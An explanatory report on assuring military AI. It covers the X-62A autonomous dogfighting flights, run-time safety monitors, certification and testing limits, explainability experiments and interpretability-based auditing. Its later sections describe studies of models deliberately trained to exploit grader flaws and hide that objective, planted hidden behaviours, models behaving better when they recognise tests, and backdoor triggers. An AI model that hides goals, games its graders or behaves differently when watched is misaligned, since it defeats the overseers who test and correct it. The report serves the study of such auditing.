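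The X-62A is also called VISTA, for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, because its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California had flown it for about two decades before engineers gave it the computing power for machine learning in 2022, according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication.

### From simulation to dogfights

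DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started with simulated combat in its 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, which eight research teams entered. The winning agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the simulator. An agent here is a trained program that repeatedly reads data such as the aircraft's position and speed and issues flight commands. The trials led to the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, and the move from simulated F-16s to a real one took less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

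The Air Force Research Laboratory says ACE and an Air Force programme on longer-range combat shared 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. The agents fought only simulated opponents. They flew the jet for more than 17 hours that month, according to I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*.

Writing for the Air Force, Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, or little more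 than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

Officials would not disclose how often the agents won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, cited classification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The public therefore learned more about the flights' safety than about the agents' combat performance.

Two pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off. Kohler reports that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they had not needed to take control during the run-up either. That is a good record, but it covers only human decisions to intervene. Neither account gives the number of times the automatic system disconnected an agent. An auditor would want that number because it would show how often the agents approached the limits.

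Later tests came closer to real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had criticized the X-62A for lacking real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In missile-evasion tests that The Aviationist (2026) covered in February, the agent took control when warned of a surface-to-air missile and flew the escape while a safety crew stood by. The missile was simulated, according to Army Recognition. In April 2026 the Air Force supplied a real sensor, an infrared pod, and the agent used its data to intercept a live T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. It does not mention jamming or any attempt by the T-38 to escape, so the tests probably still lacked a contested environment and an uncooperative opponent.

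The Air Force is also moving beyond its single research jet. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a converted standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. For X-62A flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, the organisers had planned to pick three proposals but received more than 30, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

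### How the Air Force made the flights acceptable

No one could prove mathematically how the agents would behave, so ACE trained and tested them for compliance with a set of rules. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon's list. Some rules kept the jet away from the ground, other aircraft and the edge of its flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and loads it can safely withstand). Others, which the Pentagon called "ethical requirements", covered combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

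The agents learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could have won with a turn that would break a real jet. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said that live engagements began only after the simulations showed the agents to be routinely safe.

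Johns Hopkins APL then connected each team's agent to the jet through a common software framework. It built the training rules and safety protocols into the framework and monitored them before flights. APL had also developed algorithms that flew the X-62A, so it was partly checking its own work at this step.

During flight, the agents were constrained by a system of "safety trips" that engineers had proven in the late 1990s and left unchanged for the AI tests. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip things still look bad at first, then slowly improve. The system is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor takes over when an untrusted controller is about to leave safe limits. The pilots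 could not have kept the flights safe alone. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, put the best possible human reaction time at a few tenths of a second, which leaves little time to judge a nose-to-nose pass that is going wrong.

The trips also allowed the Air Force to change agents quickly. Engineers swapped agents in minutes and sometimes loaded new software after take-off. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that his team could update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. The safety argument did not depend on the agent behaving well, so a new agent did not invalidate it. The argument is weaker for changes to the software that connects the agent to the jet, because a fault there might interfere with the handover. The official accounts do not break down the 100,000 changed lines between the agent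 and this connecting software.

Gray said every test was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. He was describing the agent together with the trips, the pilots and a cautious test plan, and the agent might be much more dangerous without them. The Air Force expects to buy more than a thousand uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and Kendall has said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. After a trip on one of those drones, there would be no pilot on board to take over, so the automatic recovery would have to be good enough to return the drone to safe flight without one.

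### How a run-time monitor works

In September 2024 the Test Pilot School flew a newer monitor, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. Its designers, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, published most of the mathematics in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Guardrails reduces the controller's authority gradually, whereas a safety trip removes it at once.

Guardrails uses a simplified model of how the aircraft moves, a backup manoeuvre (a level turn through 180 degrees) and a safety function for each limit. The safety function *h* measures the margin to a limit. For an altitude floor, *h* is the aircraft's height minus the floor's height. When several limits apply, Guardrails uses the smallest margin.

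The present margin is not enough, because a diving jet may still be above the floor but unable to pull out in time. Guardrails therefore keeps predicting what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started now. Over a prediction period of *T* seconds, it calculates

*h*ᵢ = the smaller of (the lowest value of *h* during the *T* seconds) and (*h*ᵦ at the end of them),

where *h*ᵦ is positive if the jet has by then completed the turn. Suppose a jet is diving through 20,000 feet towards a floor of 18,700 feet, and the predicted recovery bottoms out at 18,900 feet. The jet has 1,300 feet to spare at present, but Guardrails would use a margin of no more than 200 feet.

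It then mixes two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β × *h*ᵢ) while *h*ᵢ is positive, and 1 otherwise.

Far from any limit, λ is close to zero, and the pilot or agent flies normally. At the limit, λ reaches 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how abrupt the change is.

A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, although it bobbed up and down near the limits as control shifted back and forth. Singletary and colleagues report success in every scenario, but in the tests with an upper limit of 4 g, the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. The equipment that moves the control surfaces behaves in a more complicated way than it does in the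 model. The proof of safety applies to the model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind, so engineers still have to show that the real aircraft is close enough to it. Singletary runs a company that sells this technology.

Testing against a hostile human pilot is demanding, but an agent might produce combinations of commands that no pilot would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor supervising a neural network, though only in a simulation of the X-62A.

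All of these monitors work with black-box access to the agent, because they use only the aircraft's state and the commands it receives. An air force could therefore adopt run-time assurance without waiting for progress in interpretability, and a supplier could keep the agent's weights secret. An auditor would concentrate on the monitor and the limits the engineers chose.

### Why a trained network does not fit DO-178C

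Civil aviation also allows uncertified software to fly on experimental aircraft, so the X-62A's test flights were less of an exception than they might seem. Getting a learned system approved for routine service is harder. Conventional airborne software is usually approved under DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA issued in 2011. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

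Developers following DO-178C break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them into code. For example, one requirement might be to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Detailed requirements would then specify how the software reads the height and gear position, and how it triggers the alarm. The developers record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it. They must also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements, and they must remove or justify any code that has none.

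At Level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The landing-gear warning has two conditions, so three tests are enough: the aircraft low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. The alarm should sound only in the first. Code that left out the gear check would fail the second.

A dogfighting agent might be required to stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft. Its designers would include a penalty for coming too close in the reward, and training would then adjust perhaps millions of weights. Nobody could trace the 500-foot rule to the weights that implement it, or trace a particular weight back to a requirement that explains its value.

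The coverage tests still run, but they are no longer informative. The code for a typical network repeats the same few operations, mostly multiplication and addition, whatever the input, so a handful of tests may exercise every line. A badly trained network would score as well as a good one, because both use the same code and differ only in their weights.

Civil aviation bodies acknowledge the problem. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements in the conventional way. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of existing standards, explains how and why those standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

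### The civil rules for machine learning

That review was the first product of a joint committee that SAE, an American engineering standards body, formed in 2019 with EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics. The committee is now writing a standard for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The standard was still a draft in early December 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave a new target of 31 December.

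EASA is writing its own rules, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from a set of examples, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and it was still moving towards such requirements in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

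In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which people have little or no chance to intervene. The guidance is meant to support future rules. EUROCAE's report on what reinforcement learning would require beyond ED-324 is due in June 2027, four and a half years after the X-62A first flew with AI agents.

The civil bodies have thus left the combination that a combat drone would need until last. An air force could still borrow from the earlier drafts. EASA wants evidence that a system works within declared operating conditions, that its training data represent those conditions, and that someone monitors it for deterioration after it enters service. Peacetime training flights could meet those demands, but in a war the enemy would try to create conditions that the developers had not declared.

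### The limits of testing

If regulators cannot trace the software, they would need a discouraging number of flight hours to show that it is safe. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *p* per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is about e^(−*pn*). Testers can rule out a given rate at 95% confidence if a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of no failures. That requires *pn* to be at least ln 20, or about 3, so *n* hours without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/*n*.

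The December 2022 flights provide about 17 hours of data. If there were no failures, they could rule out only failure rates above 3/17 per hour, or about one every six hours. The data cannot support even that limit, because the hours came from several agents and engineers were changing the software. If the 27 intercepts of April 2026 were independent and there were no unsuccessful attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10.5%.

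Supporting the airliner limit of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. An air force would accept more risk than an airline, but even a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours would require 300,000 failure-free hours, more than 17,000 times the December total. After a significant software change, the earlier hours might no longer count.

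Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered possible ways round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Developers can fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement, but the remaining faults appear so rarely that testing still takes too long. Having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one still works if another fails, is more promising but depends on the versions failing independently. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if even one in 1,000 of those failures had a shared cause, they would fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often for an airliner. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.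 Developers would again need billions of hours of testing to show that shared failures were rare enough.

An agent and its monitor can fail in the same situations. Suppose an agent issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop one such command in a million. Multiplying the two gives one accident in a billion hours, if the monitor is no less reliable in the situations where the agent is dangerous. That may not be true of a fighter, because a simplified flight model is likely to be least accurate in violent manoeuvres, and an agent trained to win dogfights will probably fly more of them than a cautious pilot would.

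Simulation can supply billions of hours of simulated flight, but if the simulator and the monitor use the same wrong assumption about the aircraft, the error won't show up until the real jet behaves differently.

Butler and Finelli's argument also applies to the conventional software that airliners use extensively. DO-178C does not require a failure rate for that software. Regulators accept it because developers have followed a strict process and can explain what each part does. The best case for run-time assurance is that the proof of safety would depend on a much smaller program that engineers can trace, rather than on a network that nobody can. Engineers would still have to argue that the limits are right and that the backup manoeuvre works on the real aircraft.

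### Limits a monitor can and cannot enforce

Armed forces could use the same method for other machines whose safe limits they can measure. A monitor could keep a drone inside a training area, stop a robotic vehicle before it hit a wall or keep an uncrewed ship out of shallow water. The Air Force is already extending the idea. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, in April 2026 it tested safety rules on the X-62A that prevent an autonomous vehicle from breaking operational limits set by its user. An enemy could make some of these limits less dependable, for example by jamming or faking the satellite navigation signals a monitor uses to track a vehicle's position.

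A monitor can also check compliance with some of the Pentagon's "ethical requirements." For example, it can calculate whether a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, as long as it has accurate positions for both aircraft.

Whether a target is lawful is a different kind of question. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Guardrails describes the aircraft with eight numbers, including its height, heading and roll angle, but no similar list describes the status of a person on the ground. There is also no agreed formula for converting civilian harm and military advantage into a margin that must stay above zero.

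Commanders can use substitutes that a monitor could enforce, such as marking a hospital as a no-strike zone or preventing a weapon from firing outside a certain area. But an ambulance can drive into the permitted area, and enemy troops can move into the hospital. Engineers could instead give the monitor an image-recognition model's estimate of what the target is, but the monitor would then depend on another trained network with the same tracing and testing problems as the one it supervises.

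The backup action is also harder to choose, because holding fire is dangerous too for an air-defence battery like the Patriot. Testers would also have trouble counting failures. An altimeter shows immediately when a jet has dropped below its minimum altitude, but investigators may need months to establish who was in a vehicle, and lawyers may still disagree about whether it was a lawful target.

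## Explaining AI decisions to soldiers and auditors

A run-time monitor can stop a jet from hitting the ground even if nobody knows how the agent flying it makes decisions, but it is little help when an image-recognition model labels a lorry as a missile launcher and somebody has to decide whether to believe the label. The operator may have only seconds to decide. An auditor, who may have months, needs to find out whether the model has learned to recognise launchers or only something that often appears beside them in photographs, such as a dirt road. American military researchers worked mainly on the operator's problem from 2017 to 2021. AI companies have since done much of the work on the auditor's problem, but their tools for examining a model's internals do not yet reliably work better than questioning the model carefully.

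### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017 because the Pentagon wanted to use the most accurate machine-learning methods, especially deep neural networks, but these tended to be the hardest to understand. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the people the programme was meant to help. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of images and other data, and has to choose which to pursue because many are false alarms. An operator who has sent out an autonomous vehicle has to decide which missions to trust it with next.

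Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep networks to learn features people could recognise, or added software that generated explanations. Others used more readable models, such as lists of if-then rules with probabilities attached. In a third approach, model induction, researchers treat the original model as a black box, record its outputs for many inputs, and fit a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

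Gunning and Aha argued that researchers had to judge an explanation by its effect on people. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator, gave the teams a template for experiments with four conditions. Users did a task either with the new system, which gave them full, partial or no explanations, or with a conventional system that could not produce any. Comparing full explanations with none isolates the effect of the explanations, and comparing the new system with the conventional one shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its accuracy. The researchers measured how satisfied users were, how well they predicted the system's behaviour, how well they performed, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

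*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of July 2021 slides by Turek, a DARPA programme manager, reports that the studies eventually involved 12,700 people, 10,800 of them working unsupervised, for example online. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse, which is a serious drawback for a crew under attack.

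Some of the methods also helped developers and testers. One technique checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5% to 88.9%. A tool from Carnegie Mellon University helped people find backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model to make it misclassify an image. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than the automated detectors alone.

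A failed explanation can reveal a flaw in the AI system itself. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play Amidar, a 1980s video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team tried to explain each move by working out what would have changed it, but the explanations made no sense. After a long search for bugs in their own software, the researchers began to suspect the agent. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the change should have made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy to explain.

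In the team's final study, participants played the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to hand control to an AI helper. The AI was too complex to explain during play, so participants studied its decisions afterwards in a replay. They then understood its strengths and weaknesses better and scored higher, while Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version had failed because the AI's behaviour was too complicated to teach a non-expert in about an hour. Participants also brought firm and often wrong ideas from other games about how an AI behaves. Soldiers will presumably bring similar ideas from targeting systems they have used before, or from chatbots at home.

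### Convincing explanations that mislead

An explanation can describe the world accurately without showing how the model reached its decision. When DARPA planned its programme, one idea was to train a second network to explain the first network's decisions. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that the second network could do so without identifying the features the first had used. Given a photograph of a launcher, it might write "long tube on a wheeled chassis", which is true, even though the first network had responded to the dirt road. The operator would see the tube in the photograph and feel reassured. Model induction, which approximates the original model with a simpler one, has a similar weakness. If the simpler model matches the original 95% of the time, the remaining 5% may include the cases where the original is wrong.

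Language models can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, which overseers can read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, considers how AI systems might become harder to audit. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to what they do.

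Even an accurate explanation may increase trust without improving judgement. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Druce, Harradon and Tittle showed users how well a game-playing agent was doing and how well it would do in similar situations, along with a written summary. Users' trust and acceptance rose significantly, but that is an improvement only if they were too sceptical before.

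Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right, and operators accept 70% of both the right and the wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90% for both, operators will accept 180 more correct recommendations and 20 more mistakes. Average performance would improve, but a commander might not consider this a success if the 20 mistakes involved friendly aircraft. A useful explanation would raise acceptance of the 900 and lower acceptance of the 100, so experimenters have to report the two acceptance rates separately.

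### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Psychologists call relying too much on automated advice "automation bias" and rejecting an algorithm's good advice "algorithm aversion". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

Participants had five practice rounds in which they learned whether each answer was right. They then had ten harder rounds, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, they usually received advice from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The experimenters also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether the advice would be correct.

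People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this. The result fits that theory, but changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is right. There are also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

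In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

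Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% right during practice, while the civilians got 52% and would have scored about 50% by guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the cadets were also less likely to change their answers regardless of the advice, and someone who never listened to the AI would show no automation bias on this test, so some of the gap may come from stubbornness.

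The study's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing, because they seem to include rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed, and to count some of that agreement as rejection. The study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and describes counting only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), whether or not they agreed with it. The percentages use 516, which is nearly all of them.

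Audits could themselves cause automation bias. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An audit certificate might likewise make a missile crew more willing to follow a system, even if the auditors had done poor work. A crew would learn more from a certificate that gave the system's error rate and the conditions in which testers had measured it.

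Both experiments tested advice given without explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite other research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to check the output themselves, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. They also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the aid is consistently accurate. So as a model improves, the people checking it, including operators who review targets suggested by software, may become worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

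### Looking inside a model

Auditors with white-box access can record a model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates at each stage of processing an input, so they do not have to rely on the explanations it generates. But it is difficult to work out what thousands of these numbers mean.

A probe is the simplest tool for this. To find out whether a model represents civilian status, researchers might collect 1,000 descriptions of civilian aircraft and 1,000 of military ones, then record the activations for each as a list of numbers, *x*. They train a small classifier to calculate

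score = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *w* gives each activation a weight and *b* sets the threshold, so that a score above zero means "civilian". If this works on new descriptions, the activations contain information about civilian status. The model may still ignore that information when it chooses a target, so researchers also alter the activations and see whether the output changes. A probe only finds what the auditor thought to look for.

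Sparse autoencoders search for concepts without such a list. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers suspect that models store more concepts than they have activations by representing each concept as a pattern across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations at the point they studied. Their autoencoders turned these into 73,728 possible "features", nearly all of them zero for any given piece of text, and then tried to rebuild the original activations:

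*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … (plus a constant),

where *d*₁ is the pattern for the first feature and *z*₁ is how strongly it is present. In the standard version, training minimises

(the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*) + λ × (the sum of all the *z* values).

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name, such as "legal terminology".

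Circuit tracing connects features to show how a model reached one answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from similar features, run a single input through it, and calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the answer. After they discard the weak links, they might have a diagram in which "wheeled chassis" and "long tube" lead to "missile launcher". They suppress one of those features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram implies, because the substitute may have reached the same answer by a different route. The diagram covers only one input, so an auditor would need to trace many.

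Researchers have good reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four captured about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally look like a fair result, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were the most common ones. Military auditors would often be looking for rare features, such as a response to an unusual vehicle marking.

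The same researchers then trained autoencoders on real models but fixed some parts at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the standard scores whether an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful. Probes are also a strong alternative to autoencoders. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes experiments in which the apparent advantage of autoencoder features for classification shrank when they were compared with better-designed ordinary probes.

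### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors mainly want to know whether such tools help them find a real problem. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained a language model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, including by exploiting the software's flaws. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

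Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. The result seems to favour white-box access, but it is hard to separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data. Some of the successful teams found useful evidence by searching the data, which requires no understanding of the weights. With only four teams, there was also a one in four chance that the single failure would be the black-box team's even if access made no difference.

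In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale with AI auditors. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russian geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

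| Tools available to the AI auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor dictates | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus altering activations to make the model more "honest" | 22.3% |

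The three best methods did not examine the model's internals. They needed many prompts, which a second AI generated. Similar methods without that help were no better than conversation with the model. The three methods also require control over the raw text that enters the model, which a normal chat window does not allow. A supplier could give a military auditor that control without handing over the weights.

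White-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained more strongly against confessing, the tools made the auditor slightly worse on average. Altering activations to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these. Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor find one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, in 8 of 16 attempts instead of 1, but two of the black-box methods found it in 15.

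The auditor often failed to use good evidence. In one case, an autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles instead. The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger auditor might benefit more from the same tools.

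These experiments may still make auditing look easier than it is, because the researchers planted each fault deliberately and with limited extra training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that an AI auditor was more successful in black-box tests of models that stated their planted bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). A fault that a model never mentions would be harder to find, and an enemy tampering with a military model would try to plant that kind.

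AI companies use some of these methods before they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, describes how researchers suppressed activation patterns linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them. A model that can tell trials from combat could likewise behave better in a defence ministry's acceptance trials than it would in a war.

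### What a military rule could require

Official guidance often says that military AI should be understandable. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) set out practices for the US National Security Commission on AI that would make systems understandable and reliable. They also observe that governments have struggled to turn such principles into concrete actions. A ministry writing a contract would have to specify requirements an auditor can check.

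Many engineers would ask only for measured reliability. Doctors prescribe some medicines without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. If one classifier mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones and another mistakes 3% but provides excellent explanations, civilians are safer with the first. This argument is weaker in war, where an enemy can look for conditions that nobody tested. An agent's good score in the game Amidar proved misleading, although Druce and colleagues exposed the problem by changing the game and watching the agent, rather than by examining its network.

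Complete records are the easiest thing to require. A system could store each input and output, the model's version and settings, and what the operator did next. Investigators of an accident like the Patriot shootings could then rerun the decision, changing one input at a time to see what mattered. The records could stay classified. They would not show why the network responded as it did, but they are needed to calculate its error rate in service. People who prefer measured reliability to explanations should therefore want them too.

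A rule could also require suppliers to test any explanation they show to operators, which makes more sense than demanding an explanation for everything. Testers would give explanations to some operators and not others, plant mistakes in the advice, and count how many each group followed. To detect a fall from 18% to 8% in the share of mistakes followed, roughly the gap between the civilians and the cadets, they would need only about 175 wrong recommendations in each group. This assumes independent decisions, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. They would have to repeat the test after major updates. Suppliers might reasonably argue for spending the money on a more accurate model instead. The ministry should then measure the accuracy of the operator and the model together, because a better model can make its operator less careful.

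White-box access for auditors with security clearance is harder to negotiate. The best argument for it is that reliability tests are poor at finding sabotage. If a backdoor responds only to a particular symbol painted on a vehicle, a classifier could pass a million ordinary tests and still fail whenever the enemy used the symbol. Auditors who can search the training data and examine the weights have a better chance of finding the backdoor. The 2026 evidence suggests they could still easily miss it, so a ministry should not treat a failure to find one as proof of safety. It could require access now and wait to set any pass mark for interpretability until the tools improve.

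The strictest option is to bar opaque models from certain uses. A ministry could enforce this without waiting for better research. The ban would reduce performance only slightly for tasks such as classifying a radar track by its speed, height and angle of descent, where a readable program works almost as well. It would reduce performance much more for recognising vehicles in photographs, where neural networks are far more accurate than rules people can write down. The ministry would also have to define "readable", since a set of 10,000 simple rules may be no easier to follow than a network. Readable code does not guarantee safety either, as the Patriot failure at Dhahran showed. But congressional auditors traced that failure to a particular fault in the code, which investigators cannot yet reliably do with a large neural network.

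## Commercial AI models on classified networks

The Patriot's programmers wrote its code for one weapon, but American forces now also use large neural networks that companies built mainly for civilian customers. Civilian government scientists may test such a model for dangerous abilities before its release, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it again before operational use on a classified network. Once it is in service, the company that trained it may be unable to see how it behaves. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court after Anthropic insisted on two limits on how the armed forces could use them.

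### Civilian testers in classified settings

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces that CAISI will evaluate their models before deployment.

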